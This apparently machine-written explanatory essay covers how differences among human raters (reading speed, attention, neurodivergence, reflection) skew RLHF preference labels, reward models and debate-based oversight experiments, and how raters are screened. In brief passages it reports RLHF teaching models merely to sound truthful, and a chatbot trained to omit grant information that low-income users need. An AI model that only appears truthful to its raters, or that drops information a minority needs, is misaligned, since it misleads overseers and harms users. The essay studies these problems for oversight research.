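# How the cognitive diversity of human raters shapes preference data and oversight results

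## Raters, judges and the ways people differ in reading and thinking

Companies that build large language models pay raters to read the models' answers and pick the better ones, then use those picks to train or test the next version of the model. Other people read a model's output to catch its mistakes. In research experiments, a judge decides which of two answers is right. At work, an overseer, such as an insurance clerk who reviews a model's decisions on claims, can stop or correct the system. These jobs consist mostly of reading and evaluating text, and people differ a good deal in how they do that. They vary in how much they enjoy long arguments, and some have dyslexia or struggle to follow a dense paragraph.

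Recruitment and screening can produce a typical-rater pool, a group with few people who read, pay attention or respond in unusual ways. This raises the questions of whether models pick up a bias when they learn from the pool's choices, and whether experiments with judges from such a pool predict how overseers will perform on the job.

### One label, from the screen to the model

Two hypothetical raters, Ruth and Omar, compare two chatbot answers to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The short answer gives a number of days in two sentences. The long one gives the same number, then four dense paragraphs on spores and reheating, with a warning near the end against leaving the rice out overnight to cool. Both raters choose the short answer. Ruth read both answers in full and likes answers that stop once they have dealt with the question. Omar reads slowly, found the long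 answer tiring and gave up in the second paragraph, so he never reached the warning.

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose, so two raters who choose the same answer leave identical labels. Rating screens often let raters express more than that choice. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version November 2026) describes an early Anthropic screen on which raters could add notes. Some early projects also used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but developers then reduced it to a binary signal for training, so a firm choice and a weary one counted the same. Lambert also points out that both answers can be wrong, so a label doesn't show that the chosen answer is correct.

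The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the model until the chosen answers mostly score higher than the rejected ones. In the standard set-up, the model receives only the text and no information about Ruth or Omar, so it can learn only which features of a text, such as brevity, are associated with being chosen.

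The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the language model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises this adjustment as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of the others. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One pair of labels about rice would have no noticeable effect, but if a large share of the raters prefer shorter answers, the model starts giving shorter answers to other people, on subjects unrelated to rice.

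That is a fair reading of what Ruth wanted, but not of what Omar wanted, since he might have been happiest with the longer content in short paragraphs and the warning at the top. If the developer showed both raters that version, Omar might well switch and Ruth would not, but the label doesn't record this difference.

Actual preference data also have a length problem, usually in the opposite direction. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that preference data can carry into a model, and considers it easier to detect and mitigate than flattery. Deciding what to correct may be harder than detecting the bias, because some raters pick the longer answer for its thoroughness, while others skim and take length as a sign of effort. A developer would want to remove only the second preference.

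### One debate, from question to verdict

RLHF works only as far as raters can tell a better answer from a worse one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when raters can't tell true from false, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. Debate rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

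Michael and colleagues tested the idea mainly with people standing in for the AI debaters. Each question concerns a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, which the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The judge sees two possible answers, one of them right, and first gives each a probability. Both debaters then submit opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns. A debater gets 750 characters per turn, and up to 250 of them may be direct quotations from the story, which the software highlights so the judge knows they are genuine. On each turn, the judge can ask questions, then revises the probabilities and either continues the debate or ends it with those probabilities as the verdict.

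The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. If a judge favors the correct answer, moving from 70% to 90% raises the score by about 0.36, enough to offset seven more rounds of reading. Moving from 90% to 95% offsets fewer than two. The scoring therefore rewards honest probabilities and gives judges a reason to stop reading when another round would add little confidence.

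Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. The expert argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise, and gets twice as much space per turn as a debater. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one non-expert facing one unreliable source. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, they found no difference between the two methods.

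The same 19 people served as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They were probably much more comfortable with dense, adversarial prose than most people. A reader without their background, such as an insurance clerk, might judge as well as they did or much worse. The experiment can't show which, because it compared debate with consultancy and did not compare different kinds of readers.

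The judges' mistakes in debates suggest that the kind of reader could matter. In a third of them, the judge had ended the session after a single round, or right after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond. Someone like Ruth might stop there because she likes to settle things quickly, and someone like Omar because he is tired of reading. Both would give the same verdict, but clearer formatting would help only Omar.

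### Four kinds of difference, and how researchers measure them

**Cognitive style** is a person's habitual way of taking in and weighing information, as distinct from ability or opinion. One of the two measures that matter most here is need for cognition, a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the standard 18-item version, people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. A rater could score high and still like short answers, because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily enjoy reading padding.

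Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it. Researchers test it with short trick problems. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) uses this one as an illustration: how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long? Many people multiply and say 27, but the answer is zero because a hole has no dirt in it.

People vary widely on such problems. Weatherhead and colleagues gave a new four-item test to 473 British and American adults from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. Only 8% got all four right, 69% got one to three, and nearly a quarter got none. Earlier work they cite found that people with a higher need for cognition score only slightly better on reflection tests, so the two measures are poor substitutes for each other.

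Online raters may score well on reflection tests because they have seen the items before and remember the answers. In that study, each item of the older test was already familiar to between 41% and 75% of participants, compared with 5% to 32% for the new items. The researchers therefore estimated statistically what each person would have scored on the older test if none of its items had been familiar. Researchers who skip this step risk mistaking survey experience for reflection. The problems also require some arithmetic and careful reading, so a score never measures thinking style alone.

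For raters, **attention** means the ability to stay focused on a dull task. A common laboratory measure is the Sustained Attention to Response Task, in which digits from 1 to 9 flash up one at a time and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Pressing on a 3 counts as a lapse. Attention checks in online surveys instead place an instruction such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here" inside a question. They catch people who skipped a line, but they are weak evidence of how well people concentrate in general.

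**Reading speed** is the number of words a person reads per minute with adequate understanding. In the Nelson-Denny Reading Test, readers mark the line they have reached after one minute and later answer multiple-choice questions on the passage, which helps distinguish fast reading from skimming. A rater who compares 40 pairs of 600-word answers has 48,000 words to read, which takes three hours and twenty minutes at 240 words a minute and six hours and forty minutes at 120. If raters are paid per comparison, the slower reader either earns half as much per hour or starts to skip text.

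**Disability and neurodivergence** overlap only partly. Disability includes low vision or limited use of the hands, which can make a rating screen hard to use without affecting how a person thinks. Surveys often measure disability by asking about difficulties instead of diagnoses. One question in the Washington Group's short set, which many national censuses use, is whether a person has difficulty remembering or concentrating, with four answers from "no difficulty" to "cannot do at all". A neurodivergent person has a condition such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia that makes their attention, reading or social judgement different from most people's. Researchers may ask whether a clinician has diagnosed such a condition, arrange an assessment, or use a screening questionnaire. For example, people completing the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale rate how often they have trouble wrapping up the final details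 of a project once the challenging parts are done.

These methods identify different people. A diagnosis depends on access to a clinician, and a screening questionnaire flags some people who would never be diagnosed. Omar may have dyslexia without knowing it. He may also be reading in his second language, or reading carefully. A study that records only whether raters have dyslexia does not measure how fast they read.

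### Group, belief and passing state

Demographic group is the easiest of these to confuse with the four differences, partly because it is easy to record. Ruth and Omar could share an age, sex, nationality and level of schooling. A developer could balance a pool on all of these and still have no slow readers in it. Disability is a less clear case, since many surveys list it among the demographic questions. But a developer who knows that a rater ticked the box still knows little about how that rater handles a long answer.

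Prior belief is a separate confounder. A rater who is already sure that rice keeps for a week will favour the answer that agrees, whatever its length. Michael and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using fictional stories, which gave judges almost nothing to go on in advance. The judges' initial probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Ordinary preference labels don't record what the rater believed beforehand.

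Ratings can also depend on a rater's passing state, such as fatigue, hunger or deadline pressure. A trait is what a person is typically like from week to week, whereas a state can change within the hour. Repeating the same comparison on different days helps to separate them. If Ruth picks the short answer only at the end of a shift, her preference partly reflects her state. The repeats also measure her rater consistency, meaning how reliably she gives the same answer to the same comparison. But consistency does not show why a rater prefers an answer. Omar might score as highly consistent because he always chooses the short answer, and always because long text wears him out. To find out what drives his choice, a researcher would have to change the layout or the time allowed and see whether his choice changes. Traits and states also affect each other. A slow reader, for example, spends more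 hours reading and so has more time to get tired.

Direct evidence of how these differences affect preference data requires a trait measure and a preference label from the same person. Weatherhead and colleagues measured traits but collected no preference labels. Developers do collect labels, but their public training summaries include no information on how their raters read or think.

### How much developers still use human labels

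The two main alternatives to human labels are now AI feedback and rubrics. With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead of a human rater. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. With rubrics, a model scores each answer against a list of criteria written by experts or other models. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where correctness can't be checked automatically.

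The leading developers still use human preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve its models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) includes human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that experienced professionals helped create examples of office work but does not mention preference labels. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the standard method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and a model that judges answers, using "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI labels used to train the leading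 models is unknown.

Rubrics don't remove the problem of the two raters. One of Lambert's examples, for a prompt about a museum exhibit, includes a criterion that the answer avoid unnecessary detail. Anyone applying that criterion to the rice answers has to decide whether the warning about cooling is necessary, and the decision that suits Ruth would not suit Omar.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. That is probably right on average, but some of what looks like noise may be real differences between people, which AI raters seem bad at reproducing. Weatherhead and colleagues instructed models to play people with set levels of need for cognition and reflection. The models filled in the need-for-cognition questionnaire much as real people had. On the reflection problems, every person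 simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks, including those assigned the lowest level of reflection. With three other models, between 49% and 85% of the simulated people got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of the human participants.

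## How differences between raters enter a learned reward

The noise Lambert sees in human labels would cancel out over many labels if it affected every rater and answer alike. When some raters are less consistent than others, or want different things, the formula that turns choices into scores determines whether the noise still cancels out.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, or reward, and makes the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depend on the gap between the two scores:

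P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the formula in reverse, so if raters pick A in 73% of comparisons, a gap of about 1 fits best. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

Nothing in this version refers to the rater. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out what the omission assumes, which is that raters' personal errors all have the same spread. Dropping the assumption means giving each rater two numbers:

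P(rater i picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_i · d_i))

Here d_i is how strongly rater i prefers A (negative if they prefer B), and b_i is how consistently they choose what they prefer. A rater with b_i = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high b_i almost always picks their favourite. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for online workers, with consistency set to 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for someone who clicks at random and −1 for an adversary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the ordinary model in effect sets everyone's consistency to 1.

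### Strong preferences and careful choices

Suppose Omar strongly prefers one answer (d = 2) but often loses his place in the text, so his consistency is low (b = 0.5). Ruth mildly prefers the same answer (d = 0.5) and reads carefully (b = 2). The product of d and b is 1 for both raters, so each picks that answer 73% of the time. A thousand more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that percentage but wouldn't show whose preference is stronger.

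When several explanations fit the data equally well, however large the sample, statisticians call it an identification problem. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's taste as a set of weights on several component rewards, and gets around the problem by requiring the weights to add up to one. This shows how much someone values brevity relative to warmth, for example, but not whether one person cares more than another overall, because everyone's weights have the same total.

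Choice modelling had this problem before language models did. Hess and Train (2017) point to numerous papers in that field that claim to have estimated how consistency varies between people. They conclude that those claims are wrong, because researchers can't use people's choices to separate such variation from other differences in taste.

Outside information can help distinguish low consistency from unusual taste. Many platforms include "gold" questions with known right answers, so a wrong choice indicates low consistency. But Omar could do well on short gold questions and still judge 600-word answers less consistently. Response times may also help, since people tend to choose faster when they feel more strongly.

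Shejole and colleagues avoid the need for gold questions by assuming that all raters share one set of rewards and differ only in consistency. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a family of methods built on that assumption, some of which can detect raters who systematically report the reverse of the shared ranking. This is useful against spammers and saboteurs, but it can misjudge raters whose tastes are sincere and unusual. If the algorithm gives such a rater a negative consistency, it counts each of their choices as evidence for the answer they rejected.

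Several economics experiments suggested that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk, which is probably a false finding of this type. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, gave a large sample of Danes two lists of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Random errors on the first list make people look more risk-averse than they are, and random errors on the second make them look less so. People with lower ability appeared more risk-averse on the first list and less risk-averse on the second. When Andersson and colleagues let the error rate vary with ability in their statistical model, ability no longer predicted risk aversion, only how random people's choices were.

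A study of raters could go wrong in the same way. Suppose fast readers pick the longer of two answers 80% of the time and slow readers pick it 67% of the time. Slow readers may have a weaker taste for length, but halving b while leaving d alone would produce the same drop. The researchers could check by adding pairs in which fast readers mostly pick the shorter answer. Lower consistency would move slow readers towards 50% on both kinds of pair, whereas a weaker taste for length would make them pick the longer answer less often on both.

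Some evidence suggests that distraction acts mainly on b. In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) had people make choices about gambles, money now or later, and strategic games while doing a demanding memory task. In all three experiments, the memory task mostly made people less consistent and had little effect on their underlying preferences. None of the experiments involved comparing chatbot answers, so applying the results to tired raters is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

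### Two invented pools

Differences in consistency and differences in strength can each tilt a learned reward. The pools below are invented to show how.

| Pool | Share of raters | Preference for A (d) | Consistency (b) | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven consistency | 50% | +1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Uneven consistency | 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0.378 |
| Intense minority | 80% | +0.5 | 1 | 0.622 |
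| Intense minority | 20% | −3 | 1 | 0.047 |

In the pool where raters differ in consistency, A is a two-sentence answer and B is a fuller one. Half the raters want A and half want B, equally strongly, but those who want B read slowly and make more mistakes. Raters who want A choose it 88.1% of the time, and raters who want B choose A by mistake 37.8% of the time. A is therefore chosen in about 63% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.53 higher than B's only because the raters who want it make fewer mistakes.

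The labels alone can't prove that this is a bias. If everyone's consistency were 1, the same choices would imply preferences of +2 and −0.5, which average to +0.75, so A should win. Recording who gave each label doesn't resolve this, because we could still estimate only the product of each group's consistency and preference, not the two separately. Showing a bias would require separate evidence that the slow readers are less consistent, rather than that they have weaker preferences.

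Uneven consistency among raters cannot reverse a ranking on which they all agree. A careless rater who prefers A still picks A more than half the time, so adding such raters only narrows A's lead. Uneven consistency is also harmless between two evenly matched camps if each has the same mix of careful and careless people, since the pooled choices then split evenly. It can skew the ranking when consistency is correlated with taste, for instance when slow readers both make more mistakes and want a different layout.

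Even just narrowing the gap weakens the reward's effect on the model's behaviour, because training usually weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Developers can also misjudge how consistent their raters are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, in simulations and a user study, that assuming people are more consistent than they are is particularly harmful.

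Suppose response A is a dense paragraph and response B gives the same advice in short steps. In the pool with an intense minority, most raters slightly prefer the paragraph, while a fifth find dense text hard and strongly prefer the steps. Raters in the pool choose A at a rate of 0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.047, or about 0.507, so A wins narrowly. But the average preference for A is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. The results differ because someone who already picks B 95% of the time can barely register a stronger preference through their choices. If the minority shrank to 19%, A would win however strongly they preferred B.

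Although all raters in this pool are equally consistent, their shared level of consistency determines which option wins. Halving everyone's consistency parameter, b, lowers the pooled rate for A to 0.486, so B wins. Doubling it raises A's rate to 0.585. Noisy raters choose roughly in proportion to how strongly they feel, so their pooled choices follow the average preference, although a developer needs more labels to detect it. Very consistent raters nearly always pick their favourite, so the option most of them prefer wins. A developer who screens for consistency could therefore shift a reward towards the majority's preference without changing what any rater wants.

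Screening out the minority itself has a larger effect. The pooled rate rises from 0.507 to 0.622, and the reward gap grows from 0.03, nearly a tie, to 0.5. If the minority preferred B only mildly, removing it would matter less, because A would be ahead on average even with the minority included.

### Why the reward works like a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) develop a general theory of such cases in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what day it is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer. The term comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates by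 how many rivals each voter places below them.

With only two answers, the Borda count picks the same winner as the pooled rate, so it applies to both invented pools. With three or more, a compromise can beat answers that people like better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with summaries. A third of people value a long summary at 4 points and a short one at 0, another third the reverse, and the rest value both at 0. Everyone gives a medium summary 1 point. Short and long summaries average 1.33 points each, but the medium one beats either in 50.3% of comparisons and so has the highest Borda count. A model trained on these choices would favour medium-length summaries, which no group strongly wants.

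The ranking also depends on how often each answer is shown to raters. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also compared the Borda count with the average on real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. The average put "not at all likely" first. The averages may be off, because the researchers had to assume a choice formula to estimate how strongly each group felt, but the example shows that the two rules can disagree on real survey data.

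Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, recover the average from anonymous labels, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice formula. The intense-minority pool shows why, since its pooled rate of 0.507 would be the same if everyone preferred A by a negligible 0.03. A developer therefore can't tell widespread indifference from a minority's urgent need.

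Whether the Borda count is a mistake depends on what the developer wants from the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training would teach the chatbot to leave the information out, seriously harming the few who need it. They also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and the Borda count limits such people's influence. I would not want any tenth of the raters to be able to set the reward by being insistent enough.

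The Borda ranking matches the average when the hidden differences are independent across answers and have the same spread for each answer. Random slips that affect short and long answers alike meet these conditions. Reading fatigue probably doesn't, because it grows with the length of the text.

Richer data can reduce the problem. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with just one other from the same person allows a partial correction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the ordinary model can represent a split vote only as a smaller difference in reward between the two answers. Their alternative learns both an average reward and a spread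 for each answer. Pairwise choices can't determine the scale of these two quantities, so the team adds a pair of coarse labels that sort each answer into something like good, normal or bad. In their experiments, other models supplied those labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work with labels from human raters who differ in how they read.

### When "helpful" means different things

The formula also assumes that raters are answering the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often aren't. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people.

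Consistency checks don't reveal when raters interpret the criteria differently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same label next week, so their b is high, but their d describes a different quality from another rater's. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups respond differently to the same item. A misread instruction needs to be made clearer, whereas developers might handle real differences in taste with personalised models.

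An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates how mixed readings can affect a reward. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on the helpfulness labels for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. The raters used different criteria because their instructions differed, so the experiment shows the effect of mixing two criteria, not how often raters adopt different criteria on their own.

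Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for different but valid readings of the same prompt among 20 people in Malaysia. The year of independence, for example, could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, and three participants judged each answer. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. But participants approved 65% of all the answers, and random approval at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of the prompts, so the participants' written reasons are better evidence of different readings than the 79% figure.

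Ruth might take "helpful" to mean that an answer settles the question, while Omar might take it to mean that he can finish reading it. This is a guess that extends survey research, which mostly compares demographic and cultural groups, to thinking style and reading speed. Different readings of "helpful" do no harm when one answer is better under all of them, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many comparisons with a clear difference in quality.

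### Stress across a workforce

Raters who work for the same contractor may share schedules, quotas and distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the resulting stress could push many raters' labels in the same direction. They suspect that stressed raters favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

Suppose stressed raters give 20% of the labels, and stress raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, because 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the estimate of 53% more precise. The fitted reward gap grows by about 0.12, and the effect on the language model depends on the penalty for drifting from its starting point. The odds of the comforting answer rise by 13% with a penalty weight of 1 and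 more than triple with a weight of 0.1.

If stress pushes raters' labels in one direction, averaging the labels doesn't remove the shift, even when the raters' states are independent of one another. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same workforce wouldn't expose the shift, since those labels contain it too. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes the labels seem more informative than they are. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

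Passing states are much less worrying if they vary independently and push labels equally in both directions, because their effects then average out. A bad mood that lowers a rater's opinion of both answers equally doesn't affect the comparison. Stress might mainly make raters less consistent, as the memory task did in the experiments by Olschewski and colleagues. That would pull a pair's pooled rate towards 50% without creating a preference for comfort, though a memory task is a poor stand-in for reading about abuse all day.

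Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they offer no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of comforting language are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused any difference between the stages. To test that, researchers would need to run a controlled experiment on stress or follow the same raters' labels and working conditions over time, using records that companies keep private.

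## Who is recruited to rate, and who is screened out

A slow reader's preferences can only influence a reward model if that person is hired to rate. Developers choose raters by credentials and tests. Academic researchers mostly use filters on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The filters are meant to screen out careless raters, but several could also exclude people with dyslexia, ADHD or poor sight.

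### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. According to Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI chose raters who often agreed with each other, about 76% of the time. Anthropic instead looked for strong writers, hypothesizing that they would also be better at judging which answers were helpful or harmless. Its raters agreed 63% of the time.

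Testing raters for agreement with an examiner makes sense if people disagree because they haven't read the answers, but they may also disagree because they want something different. In the invented pool, most raters slightly prefer a dense paragraph and a fifth strongly prefer short steps. On such pairs, a majority rater would agree with an examiner who shares the majority's taste 53% of the time, and a minority rater would agree 39% of the time, although both read with equal care. A real test would include many pairs with a clearly better answer, which would shrink the gap in total scores, but a developer who hired the top scorers would still end up with fewer people who want the steps.

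A writing test could work against people with dyslexia, who may judge a text well even if they spell badly. This is an inference from research on hiring in general. *The Impact of Digitized Hiring Assessments on Disabled Workers* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) found that online tests put disabled applicants at a disadvantage and may force them to reveal a disability.

Developers' descriptions of their rater pools rarely let an outsider check who was recruited or screened out. Mockaitytė's student literature review on RLHF and adults with ADHD, *How are hermeneutical injustices encoded in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)?*, collects phrases such as "40 selected contractors", "over 50 experts" and "users from 193 countries". Any of these pools could contain many slow readers or none. The review has no new data, but it reasonably points out that even in a pool with the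 same share of ADHD as the public, raters with ADHD would be a small minority, and the majority's feedback could outweigh theirs.

More recently, OpenAI has used experienced professionals for some of GPT-6 Astra's training examples. Hiring professionals may itself narrow the pool of raters, because people who struggle with dense text are probably less likely to stay in jobs that require reading a lot of it. The use of professionals also means that surveys of Mechanical Turk workers may describe the raters of 2022 better than those of 2026.

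### The case for screening

Some people who take paid online studies don't read the questions. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, an American survey experiment on health policy, 13% of 1,946 respondents failed an item that told them to select "not likely". People who failed the study's checks also tended to show other signs of inattention, such as giving the same answer down a whole list. *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* cites earlier research in which people who failed such items were also more likely to speed through the survey.

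Attention checks catch only some careless respondents. Fuermaier, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ADHD Characteristics Are Linked to Divergent Risk-Taking Behaviors*, surveyed 888 members of a paid Dutch panel and removed 277 of them, nearly a third, as probably careless. Besides using attention checks, they looked for long runs of identical answers, answers that varied too little or too much, and completion times under two seconds per item. The attention checks flagged 102 people, so a team that relied on them alone would have kept 175 of the 277.

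Raters who click at random mostly weaken the preferences recorded in the data. If they supply a tenth of the labels, an answer that attentive raters choose 73% of the time gets 71%. Raters who hand the work to a chatbot can do more damage, because their choices are biased in the same direction. If a tenth of the labels came from a chatbot that always picked the longer answer, an even split among the remaining raters would become 55 to 45, and the developer would be paying human rates for AI labels. The problem is worse in an oversight experiment, because when a judge pastes the debate into a chatbot, the experiment measures the chatbot's judgment instead of the person's.

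The usual checks are a weak defence against AI. A current model can easily follow an instruction to choose "strongly disagree", and a script can wait out a minimum reading time. Screening with trick problems could even favour bots over people, because the AI-simulated people in the study by Weatherhead and colleagues scored far higher on them than the human participants did. Identity checks or a recording of how someone moved through the text seem more promising. Attention checks will still catch careless people, but as bots get better at passing them, a growing share of those who fail will be human.

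### Language and approval rules

Two recent studies, both of which recruited on Prolific, show what requirements volunteers must meet. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, had 300 people compare chatbot answers while software recorded their reading. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 400 people judge AI debates about detective stories.

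| Rule | de Langis and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | Native speakers | Fluent speakers |
| Platform approval rating | At least 95% | 100% |
| Checks on reading | Dropped trials with under 10% of the words read | Minimum viewing time for each turn, questions on the story, no one above 400 words a minute |
| Lost to these checks | 1.9% of trials | 31 of 400 people |

The language rules exclude people who read English slowly because it is not their first language, along with many bilingual people who read it very well. If about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, as Lodoen and Orchard report, a native-speaker rule would probably have excluded many of the people who trained its models. An experiment with such a rule can't show how those raters read. Liu and colleagues require only fluency, but someone can be fluent in conversation and still find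 six turns of argument hard to follow.

On Mechanical Turk, the people who post tasks, called requesters, can reject a worker's submission. The worker then loses the payment, and their approval rating (the share of their past submissions that were accepted) falls. A lower rating can shut them out of better-paid tasks. *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) surveyed 31 disabled Mechanical Turk workers in depth. Nine had lost tasks or pay because a task didn't suit their condition. Some workers with autism or mental health conditions saw subjective tasks as a risk because they "do not think like others". One worker with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and anxiety believed that requesters had rejected answers for not being mainstream.

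That belief is hard to verify, since a requester may have had another reason. If it is right, approval ratings partly measure how ordinary a person's opinions are, which makes them a poor way to choose people whose job is to give opinions. *Accessible Crowdwork?* (Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues, 2015), which drew on 17 interviews and a survey of 631 disabled adults, also concluded that the way requesters set up tasks may harm disabled workers' reputations. Both studies rely on self-reports, so they give good reason to suspect that disabled workers have lower approval ratings, but they don't measure the gap.

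Even a small difference in rejection rates would matter under a strict approval threshold. Suppose requesters reject 0.5% of one worker's submissions and 1% of another's. After 200 tasks, the first worker has a 37% chance of having no rejections, and the second has a 13% chance. A 95% threshold would almost never exclude either of them. If the platform applies a 100% threshold literally, it magnifies a difference that is weak evidence of the quality of anyone's work. It also penalises experienced workers, who have had more chances to be rejected.

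### Who fails attention checks

*Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (Siritzky, Cox and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on traits. Participants filled in about 20 questionnaires with three attention checks spread among them. Each check was a simple multiple-choice question about the next questionnaire, and anyone who got it wrong received feedback and tried again. The researchers excluded people who needed four attempts at one check or seven in total.

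The 33 people who failed reported more symptoms of ADHD and autism than the 919 who met every criterion. They were also more impulsive and anxious, and less conscientious. The differences were moderate. If you picked one person at random from each group, the excluded person would have the higher ADHD score about 63% of the time.

Careless answering could explain some of the link between symptom scores and failed checks. Most people report few symptoms, so someone who ticks boxes at random will usually appear to have more symptoms than average. Since the symptom scores and the failed checks came from the same people in the same session, the comparison can't separate people who have trouble paying attention from people who weren't trying. A researcher could separate them using diagnoses or test scores from another occasion.

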